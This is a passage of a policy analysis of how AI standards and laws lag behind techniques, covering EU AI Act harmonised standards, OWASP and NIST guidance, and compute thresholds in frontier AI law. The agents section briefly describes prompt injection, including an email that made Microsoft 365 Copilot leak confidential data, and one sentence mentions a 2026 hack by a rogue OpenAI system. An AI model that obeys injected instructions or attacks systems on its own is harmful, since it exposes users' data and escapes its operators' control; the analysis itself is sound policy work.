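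More specific texts were still in development in July 2026, more than three years after the survey. Portail Qualité lists guidance on the risks of generative AI and the quality of its output among the ISO/IEC committee's 48 unfinished documents. A project on how to test large language models had only just begun, according to the *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2026), co-produced by the European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC). ISO and IEC approved the project almost three years after the models were widely adopted. If it uses the full 36 months that ISO allows, it will reach its approval vote in about 2029.

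### Agents

An AI agent is a model that carries out a task in several steps, using tools such as a web browser, a company's files or a payment system. Prompt injection is more dangerous with agents than with chatbots because a redirected agent can take harmful actions as well as write something wrong. In June 2025 security researchers disclosed a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that can read a company's mail and documents. An attacker could send an email that made Copilot leak confidential data without the employee clicking on anything. Microsoft fixed the flaw.

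Older security standards control what each user or program may do. They assume that a program with permission to read a file will use it as its owner intended, but an agent can have exactly the right permissions and use them on a stranger's behalf.

Mid-2025 is a reasonable starting date for the wide use of agents. In a McKinsey survey from that time, about 23% of respondents said their organisations were expanding the use of agents in at least one part of the business. OWASP published a guide to threats against agents in February 2025, before the survey, and added a top-ten list in December. Singapore's government published a voluntary framework for agents in January 2026, about six months after the survey.

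NIST's 2025 edition of its attack taxonomy discusses agents, but its work on standards for them began in earnest in 2026. In January it asked the public how to secure agents, including against indirect prompt injection. In February it launched an AI Agent Standards Initiative to support industry standards, shared technical protocols and security research. It also published a concept paper on how an agent should prove its identity and whose authority it is acting on. Requests for comment and concept papers don't count as coverage, but they show that recognition time was short.

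In November 2025, the ISO and IEC committee planned to amend ISO/IEC 22989 and a related standard to add terms for agentic AI, according to ETUC (2025). The work hadn't started, and it would cover only definitions.

### The European standards for high-risk AI

The EU's AI Act relies on harmonised standards for its rules on high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring, policing or critical infrastructure. In May 2023, more than a year before the Act became law, the European Commission asked CEN and CENELEC for standards in ten areas, including risk management, data quality, human oversight, accuracy and cybersecurity. The deadline was April 2025, according to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025, since updated), but CEN and CENELEC missed it. The Commission revised the request in June 2025 and set a new deadline of August, which they also missed.

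The first deadline was unrealistic. It allowed 23 months for the whole set, while ISO's ordinary rules allow a single project 36 months just to reach its approval vote. The Act was also not published in its final form until 14 months into that period. The second deadline is harder to explain, because the draft that became the first finished standard wasn't ready for public comment until October.

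#### Why the standards were late

The newsletter adamleonsmith, which covers AI standards, gives several reasons for the delay. The Commission's request covered many complicated subjects, and the standards bodies had limited resources. The joint committee, JTC 21, is one of the largest and most diverse in memory, so agreement took time. The Commission also asked for standards in areas with no established state of the art. The last reason bears most directly on how standards age, because the committee had to decide what good practice was while companies were still working it out.

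The committee could have saved time by adopting international texts. The JRC, the Commission's research centre, acknowledged that writing a standard from scratch can take a long time but noted that JTC 21 could draw on the work of ISO and IEC. By September 2024, however, JTC 21 had declined to develop two key standards jointly with them, according to ETUC (2024). The most obvious candidate, ISO/IEC 42001, didn't fit the Act because, according to the Commission, its goals and definitions differ from those of the quality management system that the law requires. CEN and CENELEC still put it out for comment as an ordinary European standard, one that gives no presumption of compliance.

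European standards have also run late on subjects other than AI. A revision of the cement standard has dragged on for over a decade, adamleonsmith notes, and makers of wireless devices had no harmonised standards for certain cybersecurity duties until 2025. Some of the delay must therefore come from the European system itself.

#### The emergency procedure

In October 2025 the boards of CEN and CENELEC adopted what they called exceptional measures to make the standards available by the end of 2026. A small group of experts already active in the committee would finish the six most delayed drafts. If national bodies then approved a draft at the public enquiry, CEN and CENELEC could publish it without the usual formal vote. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* defends the plan by saying that the working groups would still see each draft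 and anyone could comment through the enquiry.

The leaders of several of the projects asked for a return to the consensus-driven process. According to MLex's *Leading EU AI standard-setters ask to reinstate consensus-driven process* (2025), they objected to giving the drafts to "handpicked experts" and argued that this broke the bodies' own rules. CMS's *Speed vs Safety* (2025), a law firm's summary, reports that the drafts covered trustworthiness, datasets and bias, and that some drafters expected the change to seriously harm standardisation. The committee's chair responded with an implementation plan that took the concerns into account.

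People were already arguing about who writes these standards. *Big tech too influential over AI standards, warns report* (Kroet, 2025) describes a finding by the campaign group Corporate Europe Observatory that 55% of the committee's 143 members represented companies or consultancies. The group complained to the European Ombudsman that the process was unbalanced and opaque. The European Commission replied that seven of its officials observed the committee's work and that it reviews every standard before giving it legal effect. But when the group had earlier asked for the experts' affiliations and one working group's minutes, the department in charge said it held no such records. The European Ombudsman's *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026), a decision of 25 November, found no maladministration but suggested ways to make the process more transparent.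 Who writes the standards matters more when the drafting group is smaller, because each member has more influence on the text.

CEN and CENELEC said that if a standard skipped the formal vote, they would deal with comments from the enquiry in its next version. Until that version came out, a company would have to follow a text in which reviewers had already found mistakes.

Two weeks earlier, the boards had made another decision that may matter more for new techniques. They paused registration of AI projects that the Commission had not requested. The pause was to last until the requested drafts had been through their enquiries and the working group had dealt with the comments. A proposal that autumn for a European standard on agents would have had to wait.

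#### The first standard

EN 18286, on quality management, was the first draft to finish. The working group agreed on the text unanimously in October 2025, but the national bodies rejected it at the enquiry. Too few countries voted in favour, and they represented too small a share of the population. The draft also drew 1,288 comments, and the committee had scheduled a five-day meeting in March 2026 to settle disputes over its replies. A formal vote closed on 11 June, and CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act* (2026) announced the approval. According to Digital Policy Alert, which tracks regulation, CEN and CENELEC adopted the standard on 12 July, and the Commission's decision to reference it in the Official Journal took effect on 14 October.

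| Step | Dates | Months, roughly |
|---|---|---|
| Drafting, until the working group agreed | May 2023 to October 2025 | 29 |
| Public enquiry | October 2025 to January 2026 | 3 |
| Answering comments and the formal vote | January to June 2026 | 5 |
| Publication and the Commission's decision | June to October 2026 | 4 |
| Total | | 41 |

CEN and CENELEC had hoped to skip the vote, but they could not because the draft failed its enquiry. If it had passed, they could have left the comments for the second edition. The vote was only part of a five-month step in which the committee also answered 1,288 comments. About 70% of the time passed before the working group had a text it could agree on. The small drafting group, the measure that caused the most protest, was therefore at least aimed at the slowest part of the process.

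EN 18286 is a process-based standard that requires a company to have a system for governing, documenting and controlling its AI through the whole life cycle. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) claims that the standard "changes everything". That is an overstatement, because the standard supports only one article of the Act. A company that follows it must still find its own way to show that its product is accurate and secure, since the standards for those duties aren't finished. Because EN 18286 covers process, it should age slowly, but it also gives an engineer little help with a particular model.

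#### The postponement

The main duties for high-risk systems were due to apply on 2 August 2026, but 25 days before that date the EU adopted a regulation that postponed them. Systems on the Act's list of sensitive uses, such as hiring, now have until 2 December 2027, a delay of 16 months. AI built into regulated products, such as machinery, has until 2 August 2028, a year later than before. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) gives the late standards as one reason, along with the slow appointment of national authorities and of bodies to assess products. It says the lack of standards had made compliance a heavier burden than expected.

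Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, calls the changes "more cosmetic than real" and concludes that the EU only gained time. Raposo objects that the Act demands too much of high-risk systems, which the new dates don't change. For people who want the Act's protection, the problem is the delay. A person whom a hiring program unfairly rejects in 2027 cannot rely on duties that lawmakers had planned to have in force a year earlier. When the PCI DSS deadline for old versions of TLS was postponed, shops still had an earlier edition to follow. The EU postponed the protection itself, because its law depended on documents that didn't exist.

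The same regulation shows that lawmakers can deal with a new technique directly. It bans AI systems intended to produce realistic sexual images of identifiable people without their consent, and the ban applied from 2 December 2026. If a system isn't intended for this but could foreseeably do it, the provider must have reasonable safeguards. The introduction to the regulation gives examples, such as training the model to refuse and filtering its output, and says that adequate measures should match the state of the art. The Commission proposed the regulation in November 2025, and the whole legislative process took less than eight months. But the regulation doesn't specify how well a filter has to work, and standards committees take years to settle that kind of question.

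The other requested standards were still under development in October 2026. The committee had finished a draft on risk management the previous December, but in Germany the public enquiry did not open until 11 September 2026, with a closing date of 11 November, according to DIN's *AI Risk Management* (2026). The standard therefore can't realistically meet the end-of-year target. If it takes as long from the enquiry stage as EN 18286 did, the Commission will reference it in August 2027, about four months before the first duties apply. Another draft covered logging, transparency and human oversight in February, but by July it had become three separate drafts.

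As of October 2026, the Commission had not requested any standards for general-purpose models, the kind behind ChatGPT, although the Act's duties for their developers have applied since August 2025. It instead points developers to a voluntary code of practice, which gives no presumption of compliance. If the Commission had requested standards in October 2026 and the first one took another 41 months, it would arrive in March 2030.

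### Quick advice and slow rules

| Technique and start of the count | Text | Lag in months | Force |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection, September 2022 | OWASP list, August 2023 | 11 | Advice |
| | NIST Generative AI Profile, July 2024 | 22 | Voluntary guidance |
| | ETSI TS 104 223, April 2025 | 31 | Voluntary requirements |
| | EU cybersecurity standard, unfinished in October 2026 | More than 49 | Presumption of compliance, if referenced |
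| Generative AI, April 2023 | NIST Generative AI Profile, July 2024 | 15 | Voluntary guidance |
| | ISO/IEC guidance on risks, unfinished in July 2026 | More than 39 | Voluntary guidance |
| Agents, mid-2025 | OWASP threat guide, February 2025 | Negative | Advice |
| | Singapore's framework, January 2026 | About 6 | Voluntary guidance |

For prompt injection, each step towards legal force added most of a year or more. OWASP and NIST can publish without a vote of national bodies and can revise quickly. NIST replaced its attack taxonomy after 14 months, and OWASP reissued its list after 15. However, OWASP's list was not binding, and there was no certificate to show customers that a company followed it.

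Binding standards take a long time partly because of their legal force. If a company follows a referenced European standard, an authority that thinks the company is breaking the law has to prove it. Companies and the campaigners who want to constrain them therefore have reason to contest every sentence, which helps explain why one draft received 1,288 comments. The Commission also checks drafts before the enquiry and again after publication for this reason. Legal force doesn't explain every delay, since the ISO/IEC guidance on generative AI will have none and is still late.

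A legislature can give legal force to a quickly produced document by citing it. Under a Texas law in force since January 2026, a company that discovers its own violation through an internal review has a defence if it substantially follows the "most recent version" of NIST's Generative AI Profile, or another recognised framework. When NIST updates the profile, the defence changes without the legislature having to act. The drawbacks are that a federal agency can change what counts as a defence in Texas without the state's approval, and that the defence goes out of date if NIST stops revising the profile.

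The EU's Official Journal refers to a dated edition, EN 18286:2026, so a second edition will give no presumption of compliance until the Commission has reviewed it and published a new reference. This protects companies from sudden changes, but a revision to cover a new technique has to go through the Commission after the standards committee has finished it.

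## Comparing how the four drafting styles aged

The table lists 27 pairs, each made up of a technique and a text that dealt with it, from the histories of ciphers, defence software, aircraft, cars and chatbots. It gives the coverage lag for each pair or, where an old method failed, the time from the public failure to the new text. "Below 0" means the text came out before the technique was in wide use or, for post-quantum cryptography, before the threat was real.

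| Field | Technique or failure | Standard | Dominant style | Lag in years | Binding? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cryptography | Quantum attacks | NIST's post-quantum standards | Naming | Below 0 | US agencies |
| Cryptography | DES broken | DES standard, 1999 edition | Naming | 2 | US agencies |
| Cryptography | SHA-1 signatures attacked | NIST's 2006 instruction | Naming | 1 | US agencies |
| Cryptography | SSL and early TLS unsafe | PCI DSS 3.1 | Naming | 1 | By contract |
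| Cryptography | Password composition rules | NIST identity guidelines, 2017 | Naming | 5 | No |
| Software | Iterative development | MIL-STD-498 | Process | 7 | By contract |
| Software | Agile development | TIR45 | Process | 5 | No |
| Software | Cloud services | ISO/IEC 27017 | Process | 1 | No |
| Software | Cloud services | ISO/IEC 27001, 2022 edition | Process | 8 | No |
| Software | Off-the-shelf software | Def Stan 00-56, 2004 edition | Argument | 5 | By contract |
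| Software | Model-based development | DO-178C supplement | Outcome | 18 | Through certification |
| Software | Object-oriented code | DO-178C supplement | Outcome | 7 | Through certification |
| Software | Formal methods | DO-178C supplement | Outcome | 5 | Through certification |
| Neural networks | Fully autonomous vehicles | UL 4600 | Argument | Below 0 | No |
| Neural networks | Networks in aircraft | EASA guidance, 2021 | Outcome | Below 0 | No |
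| Neural networks | Networks in cars | ISO 21448, annex | Process | 5 | No |
| Neural networks | Networks in cars | ISO/PAS 8800 | Argument | 7 | No |
| Neural networks | Networks in cars | ISO 26262, third edition (expected) | Process | 10 | No |
| Neural networks | Networks in medical devices | US law on change plans | Process | 5 | Yes |
| Generative AI | Prompt injection | OWASP list | Naming | 0.9 | No |
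| Generative AI | Prompt injection | NIST Generative AI Profile | Process | 1.8 | No |
| Generative AI | Prompt injection | ETSI TS 104 223 | Process | 2.6 | No |
| Generative AI | Prompt injection | EU cybersecurity standard (draft) | Not settled | Over 4.1 | Yes, if referenced |
| Generative AI | Generative models | NIST Generative AI Profile | Process | 1.3 | No |
| Generative AI | Generative models | ISO/IEC guidance on risks (draft) | Not settled | Over 3.3 | No |
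| Generative AI | Agents | OWASP threat guide | Naming | Below 0 | No |
| Generative AI | Agents | Singapore's framework | Process | 0.5 | No |

Some of the style labels are debatable. OWASP's documents count as technique-naming because they recommend particular safeguards, and EASA's guidance counts as outcome-based because it sets objectives, as DO-178C does.

| Group | Cases | Median lag in years | Range |
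|---|---|---|---|
| Cryptography and passwords | 5 | 1 | Below 0 to 5 |
| Conventional software and cloud | 8 | 6 | 1 to 18 |
| Neural networks in products | 6 | 5 | Below 0 to 10 |
| Generative AI and agents | 8 | 1.5 | Below 0 to over 4.1 |
| Technique-naming | 7 | 1 | Below 0 to 5 |
| Process-based | 11 | 5 | 0.5 to 10 |
| Outcome-based | 4 | 6 | Below 0 to 18 |
| Safety argument | 3 | 5 | Below 0 to 7 |

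These cases are weak evidence that naming techniques is the better style, even though the technique-naming texts appear to have aged best. The cases are few, and they are well-documented histories rather than a random sample. The styles are also spread unevenly across fields. Five of the seven technique-naming texts are about cryptography and passwords, and three of the four outcome-based cases are supplements that one committee published together. Obsolescence is also easier to notice in most of the cryptography cases, because the breaking of a cipher is a public event with a date, whereas a committee has to notice for itself that engineers have started drawing their designs as diagrams.

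The type of publisher seems to affect a text's lag more than the drafting style does. The 14 texts from bodies that could decide alone, such as NIST, a ministry, a legislature or the card industry's council, have a median lag of about one year. The other 13 came from committees that needed agreement among outside members, and their median is at least five years. The gap remains among process-based texts alone, where the medians are 1.8 years and five years. All seven technique-naming texts came from bodies that could decide alone, so the table can't show how that style would have aged at ISO.

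Binding texts had a median lag of five years, and the rest had a median of about 2.2 years. The difference comes entirely from generative AI, where volunteers and agencies published advice quickly. In the other three fields, both groups had a median lag of five years.

### The argument for flexible drafting

People who want flexible standards usually reason in four steps:

1. Techniques change faster than standards do.
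2. Texts that name techniques therefore fail first.
3. Texts that state goals avoid this.
4. Goals still constrain what people do.

Lawyers call the resulting advice technology neutrality. Reed (2007), in *Taking Sides on Technology Neutrality*, points out that its supporters use the term in several senses. Bennett Moses (2007), in *Recurring Dilemmas*, separates two aims that are often confused: treating competing technologies fairly today and writing a law that will still work when the technology changes. A text can easily achieve the first aim without achieving the second.

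### How many changes fit into one lag

In 23 of the 27 cases the text came after the technique or the failure, or still hasn't come, so committees usually are behind. But being late once is different from being slower than the field. AES has been a good cipher for 25 years, and a standard that took five years to adopt it would still have been useful for 20. What matters is how many major changes happen while people wait for the text:

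ratio = lag / interval between major technique changes

A ratio above 1 means that the next big change usually arrives before the text about the last one.

For AI since 2020, a reasonable list of major changes is:

- June 2020: one large model that people steer by writing instructions and examples (OpenAI's GPT-3)
- January 2022: training on people's ratings, so that models follow instructions (OpenAI's InstructGPT)
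- June 2023: models that call other software (OpenAI's function calling)
- September 2024: models trained by trial and error to reason at length before answering (OpenAI's o1)
- Mid-2025: wide use of agents

That makes four intervals in 60 months, or 15 months on average. The intervals shrink from 19 months to about nine, but four numbers, the last based on a rough date, are too few to establish a trend. Someone who added image generators would get a shorter average. Someone who counted only the changes that made existing safety tests inadequate might get a longer one. The ratios therefore need a range of intervals:

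| Wait | Months | Ratio at 6 months | At 12 | At 15 | At 24 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OWASP's list, after prompt injection | 11 | 1.8 | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.5 |
| Generative AI and agents, median | 18.5 | 3.1 | 1.5 | 1.2 | 0.8 |
| ETSI's requirements, after prompt injection | 31 | 5.2 | 2.6 | 2.1 | 1.3 |
| First AI Act standard, from request to legal effect | 41 | 6.8 | 3.4 | 2.7 | 1.7 |
| Neural networks in products, median | 60 | 10 | 5 | 4 | 2.5 |
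| ISO 26262, third edition | 120 | 20 | 10 | 8 | 5 |

How often AI is assumed to change affects the answer only for documents that are updated quickly. If major changes come every two years, the typical text on generative AI keeps up. If they come every year, OWASP's list just keeps up, and if they come every six months, even OWASP's list falls behind. The slower texts in the last four rows are behind in every column, so the premise holds for them on any plausible list of changes.

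The ratio counts changes, though, and not all changes make a text less useful. Reasoning models and agents appeared after OWASP advised developers to limit what a hijacked model can do, and the advice became more useful. A standard that measured a model's danger by its answers to single questions would have aged much worse over the same two years.

### Which texts failed first

Texts that name techniques have a weakness: they settle the uncertainties people know about at the time, which may not be the ones that matter later. *How To Make Bad Law*, an article from the Society for Computers and Law, describes this problem in the detailed technical provisions that governments write to encourage a new market by removing legal uncertainty.

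In these cases, such texts did not have the shortest useful lives, which they should have had if they failed first. DES lasted 20 years from first publication to its first public failure, SHA-1 lasted ten, and AES is still in use. NIST's password advice lasted eight years, until researchers compared it with the alternatives. Britain's requirement for formal methods also lasted eight, until the Ministry of Defence published a policy for software that couldn't meet it.

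Texts that named no technique aged no better. ISO/IEC 27001 was nine years old when cloud computing came into wide use, and ISO 26262 was six years old when neural networks became an industry trend. Brooks's task force called the 1985 US defence software standard obsolete after two years. NIST's AI Risk Management Framework was three months old when generative AI came into wide use.

These failures aren't equivalent, because an incomplete process still does some good, unlike a broken cipher, which protects nobody. The dates also favor DES, which failed in 1977 if an expert warning counts as failure, as it does for the 1985 standard. So the comparison shows only that leaving techniques out of a text doesn't reliably delay its first failure, not that naming a technique makes the text last longer.

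The bigger problem with the texts that named techniques was removing old methods. In the four cases where a method needed to be removed, new text appeared within a median of 1.5 years, but organisations could still use the old method for a median of nine years after its weakness became public.

Larger studies don't support the premise. Tamura's Japanese records don't classify standards by drafting style, but in them committees withdrew management-system standards, which mostly prescribe processes, at a slightly higher rate than information-processing standards. Rae and McDermid's comparison of safety standards was inconclusive.

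US copyright law has tested neutral drafting for about four decades, with default rules that avoid naming technologies. According to Greenberg, in *Rethinking Technology Neutrality*, the law has still needed many revisions, and courts have reached different results for technologies that do the same thing. A reply, *Improving Technology Neutrality Through Compulsory Licensing*, accepts much of this analysis but blames some of the errors on judges who didn't follow the neutral approach. This is a fair defence of neutral drafting, but it is less help to drafters, who have to allow for judges and auditors who may not follow that approach.

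### Where the ageing part went

A goal can rest on an assumption about technology even if it mentions no technology. Birnhack argues in *Reverse Engineering Informational Privacy Law* that laws that name no technology still reflect assumptions about a particular one, and that people notice these assumptions only when something new doesn't fit them. Bennett Moses gives an example from the American West. Some states wanted cattle to roam freely, so they let farmers claim compensation for trampled crops only if they had put up a proper fence. This protected cattle owners as long as fencing a large farm was too expensive. Then barbed wire made fencing cheap, and the same statutes no longer kept the range open.

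Big jumps in technology cause more trouble for standards than gradual improvement does. In *On technology neutral policies for e-identity*, Whitley finds that neutral drafting of British identity policy was meant to give legal certainty but failed to deal with discontinuous changes such as zero-knowledge systems, which can let people prove that they are over 18 without revealing their date of birth. Even a policy that names no card or database can wrongly assume that an identity check reveals who someone is.

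Where general texts did last, somebody had usually moved the technical detail elsewhere:

| General text | Where the detail went | What happened to it |
|---|---|---|
| FIPS 140-2 | An annex of approved algorithms | NIST could remove DES without revising the main text |
| PCI DSS, after it stopped listing TLS versions | Auditors' knowledge of current attacks | Changes with each new attack |
| ISO/IEC 27001 | A reference list of controls | No cloud control until 2022 |
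| DO-178C | Supplements | First ones came 19 years after the previous edition |
| Rule on child-resistant bottles | A test with children and adults | Regulators changed the adults' ages in 1995 |
| HIPAA Security Rule | Each organisation's judgement, then the courts | HHS has proposed naming the measures |
| US guidance on bank models | Examiners' judgement | Regulators excluded generative AI, then wrote a separate framework for examiners |

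In each of these cases, the parts that age moved into lists, tests, guidance or the habits of people who check compliance, and the main text stayed the same partly because those were changing. This can work well, as NIST's annex shows. Anyone can also look up an annex's edition date, whereas an auditor's habits are undated and can be ten years out of date under a standard that looks current.

In *Position*, Wasi, Islam and colleagues (2026) recommend a similar approach for AI, with laws defining what is acceptable and technical standards setting out how to demonstrate it. Their model is the EU's data protection law, the GDPR, which companies often put into practice through ISO/IEC 27001. The GDPR has applied since May 2018 and names no cloud service. Companies that relied on ISO/IEC 27001 for the details had to wait until October 2022 for a cloud control in the main standard, so the law's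 wording lasted while the the standard they worked from fell behind. Wasi and colleagues acknowledge that the analogy is limited, because ISO/IEC 27001 governs how an organisation works, whereas an AI standard must also cover a model's behaviour, which can vary with each new prompt. They propose machine-readable descriptions of each AI system with explicit version numbers, so that the details can change and everyone can see which version applies.

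### Whether a goal still constrains anyone

Bennett Moses shows that making a rule more general can keep it from going out of date but can also leave it with no practical effect. A law requiring anti-lock brakes on every car would shut out any other kind of brake that works as well. Lawmakers could instead require every car to stop from a given speed within a given distance on a wet road. This is fair to all existing brakes, but not to a future car that stops slowly and bounces harmlessly off whatever it hits. A still more general rule could require cars to avoid harmful collisions in specified tests. The most general rule, "All must act so as to preserve human life", could never become obsolete, but no carmaker would change a design because of it.

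So the third and fourth premises are in tension. A goal constrains an engineer when it comes with a measurement, a limit and test conditions, and those parts go out of date. HIPAA's generic wording lasted, but it couldn't support the penalty in the M.D. Anderson case. The rule on medicine bottles has a precise test, and regulators had to change it. But Bennett Moses thinks that laws against accumulating too much market power can be very general and still work, because the goal is meaningful even when stated generally.

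Precision doesn't guarantee compliance either. In *How to Make Bad Law*, Reed (2010) warns that the certainty people expect from very precise laws may be illusory, and that over-complex laws lose much of their moral force. People who can't see a rule's purpose have little reason to do more than it literally requires. NIST's password rules, which people met by adding "123", are a good example.

*Rules Versus Standards* (Kaplow, 1992) sets out the economics of the choice. In legal writing, a rule is a precise command, such as a speed limit, and an open standard is a general command, such as a duty to drive carefully. Rules usually cost more to write, because someone has to work out the right answer in advance. Open standards cost more to use, because every driver and judge has to work it out again. People are more likely to do what a rule requires if they can cheaply find out how it applies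 to them.

A simplified version of this reasoning shows where the pace of change comes in. Let F be the extra cost of writing the rule, n the number of organisations that follow it, s what each saves per year by not having to interpret an open standard, and T the number of years before a new technique makes the rule useless. Writing the rule is worth it when

n × s × T > F

If F is $2 million and s is $10,000, n × T has to exceed 200 for a precise rule to pay for itself. For a rule that covers 500 hospitals and stays correct for ten years, n × T is 5,000. For a rule that covers ten AI developers and stays correct for one year, it is only ten, so the regulator would do better with an open standard. If thousands of companies deploy those developers' models, a precise rule for those companies could pay for itself even if it stays correct for only a few months. The calculation leaves out the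 harm people suffer when a rule is wrong or an open standard is too vague to enforce. For a dangerous technology, that harm could easily outweigh the drafting costs.

Kaplow also treats the amount of detail as a separate question from when someone supplies it. An agency can start with a general duty and add precise rules once it knows what works. HHS now proposes to do roughly this with HIPAA, though after more than two decades.

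Two American surveillance laws show how drafting style affects who decides whether a law covers new technology. In 1994 Congress required telecommunications carriers to build networks that the police could tap. Lawmakers had mostly discussed digital telephone switches, but they wrote the law in general terms. In 2005 the Federal Communications Commission applied it to broadband and internet calls, and a court agreed. The law hadn't needed amending, but it now covered services that Congress had barely considered. Another law, on recording whom a suspect calls, used the more specific phrase "numbers dialed". It also covered mobile phones without amendment, but it didn't clearly fit the internet, so in 2001 Congress had to decide what the police could collect there.

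The narrower wording stopped applying at a sensible time, when the facts had changed enough to warrant a new decision. But wording can be too narrow. In 2002 Congress required reports on an FBI monitoring tool and identified it by its model name, DCS 1000. A phrase such as "packet-capture device" would also have covered competing tools. Similarly, an AI safety standard could name a type of safeguard rather than a particular company's product.

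Letting a specific text expire is tolerable only if a general one still applies in the meantime. For surveillance, the general text was the constitutional ban on unreasonable searches. Greenberg also recommends combining the two approaches, so that legislatures write laws for known technologies while courts and agencies decide how those laws apply to new ones. Bennett Moses concludes that a legal system can be technology-neutral even though a single statute often can't, because agencies, courts and law reform bodies can keep adjusting the system. Those adjustments require staff who know the technology and have the authority to act. The bank regulator in the Capital One case had such staff but acted only after the theft.

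## Compute thresholds in frontier AI law

Lawmakers in both the United States and Europe used compute thresholds to identify the most capable AI models and place extra safety duties on them. A compute threshold is a number of training operations above which those duties apply to a model. The number is fixed, like the key length in DES, and it goes out of date mainly because developers learn to train equally capable models with fewer operations.

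### What the number counts

An operation is one addition or multiplication. For the usual kind of language model, engineers estimate the total with a simple formula:

operations ≈ 6 × N × D

Training a model takes about 6ND operations, where N is the number of weights in the network and D is the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in the training text. For every token, each weight takes part in about two operations when the model makes a prediction, and about four more when the training program works out how to adjust the weights. A model with 500 billion weights and 20 trillion tokens of text therefore needs about 6 × 10²⁵ operations. A regulator could check that figure against the hardware and the training time. For example, 30,000 chips that each sustain 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second would take about 58 days.

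A developer knows roughly how many operations a training run will use before it starts, when nobody can yet test what the model can do. For several years this count was also a good guide to capability, because models trained with more operations got better at predicting text by an amount researchers could forecast. That relationship holds only among models trained in roughly the same way, and none of the laws state this assumption.

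California's threshold of 10²⁶ operations applies to the first training run plus any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and other material changes, according to Orrick's *California’s Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025). If the developer in the example adds 2 × 10²⁵ operations of reinforcement learning, the model stays below the threshold. A later update that uses another 3 × 10²⁵ would take it over.

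### The laws and their numbers

| Rule | Date | Threshold | Main duties above it |
|---|---|---|---|
| US executive order | October 2023, revoked January 2025 | 10²⁶ | Tell the government about training, security and safety-test results |
| EU AI Act | Duties since August 2025 | 10²⁵ | Notify the Commission, test the model, reduce serious risks, report incidents, protect the model from theft |
| California's SB 53 | Signed September 2025, in force January 2026 | 10²⁶ | Publish a report on each new model and report critical incidents; larger companies must also publish a safety framework |

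New York and Illinois have since passed laws that also use the 10²⁶ threshold. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes all three state laws as concerned with transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. New York's RAISE Act originally also covered distilled models (models trained on a stronger model's outputs) and had a separate test based on the cost of computing. Amendments in March 2026 removed both and adopted California's wording, according to Maldonado's *AI’s Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too*. A bipartisan draft in the US House of Representatives would use the same threshold nationally.

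EU law presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations poses "systemic risk", but the developer can try to show that its model is less capable than the most advanced ones. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as a systemic risk on other grounds, including its capabilities.

A developer above a threshold has only the duties that the law sets. SB 53 replaced a stricter bill that California's governor had vetoed. Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53* notes that the earlier bill required annual outside audits and incident reports within 72 hours, while SB 53 allows 15 days for reports and caps penalties at $1 million per violation. SB 53 didn't cover a 2026 hack by an OpenAI system, which *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) counts among the first by a rogue AI.

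### How the number ages

Maldonado sees no strong technical basis for these definitions. When the White House chose a threshold of 10²⁶ operations in 2023, no model on the market had reached it. xAI's Grok 3 was the first to do so, in February 2025.

Ho and colleagues (December 2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, estimated that algorithmic efficiency improves about sixfold a year. If a capability needs C₀ operations today and efficiency improves by a factor g every year, then after t years it needs

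C(t) = C₀ / gᵗ

With g = 6, a capability that needed 10²⁶ operations needs 10²⁶ / 216, or about 4.6 × 10²³, after three years. The compute needed falls by a factor of ten every ln 10 / ln g years, or about every 15 months. So a model just over the American threshold could have an equally capable successor just under the European one about 15 months later.

| Efficiency gain per year | Operations needed after one year | After three years | Months to lose a factor of ten |
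|---|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 3.3 × 10²⁵ | 3.7 × 10²⁴ | 25 |
| 6 times | 1.7 × 10²⁵ | 4.6 × 10²³ | 15 |
| 10 times | 10²⁵ | 10²³ | 12 |

The calculation assumes the same steady rate of improvement for every capability, including the dangerous ones. It also assumes that improvements help small training runs as much as large ones, which is doubtful. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, gives an invented example of a method that multiplies efficiency by 1.1 in a small run but by four in a run 100,000 times larger. If many real methods work like this, a developer with 4.6 × 10²³ operations couldn't fully match a 2023 model that took 10²⁶. But even at half the estimated rate, the threshold is off by a factor of 27 after three years.

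The threshold can also become too broad. Maldonado cites a projection by the research group Epoch AI of roughly 30 notable models above 10²⁶ operations by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. The law could cover dozens of ordinary models that were trained inefficiently and still miss a dangerous one that was trained efficiently. Raising the threshold would reduce the number of ordinary models covered but increase the risk of missing dangerous ones.

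Reinforcement learning further weakens the link between operations and capability. California counts the operations used for it, but each can add more capability than an operation spent on additional pretraining on text. Epoch AI found that OpenAI used less training compute for GPT-5 than for GPT-4.5 because a smaller model was easier to train extensively with reinforcement learning. A threshold between the two amounts would have covered GPT-4.5 but not GPT-5.

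The thresholds don't count computation used to run a model after training. A reasoning model may work on a question for a second or for hours, and a user can run a thousand copies of an agent, without changing the model's training total. California's definition also doesn't mention the operations spent on a stronger model when a developer trains a new model on its outputs, a technique called distillation. The EU Act's introduction is somewhat broader, because its total includes the computation used to generate synthetic training data.

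### Claude models below 10²⁶

On 4 December 2026, Anthropic's chief science officer gave the clearest evidence so far that the American threshold has aged. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) reports that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, were trained with fewer than 10²⁶ operations. *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, quotes Anthropic as adding that many used "considerably less", and notes that the company's figure includes the training after pretraining.

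If one of these models used 6 × 10²⁵ operations, the EU would presume that it poses systemic risk, and all the extra duties would apply unless Anthropic rebutted the presumption. The model would not count as a frontier model in California, New York or Illinois, or under the House draft or the 2023 order. If it used only 8 × 10²⁴ operations, it would also be below the EU threshold, and only a decision by the Commission could bring it under the EU's duties for systemic risk.

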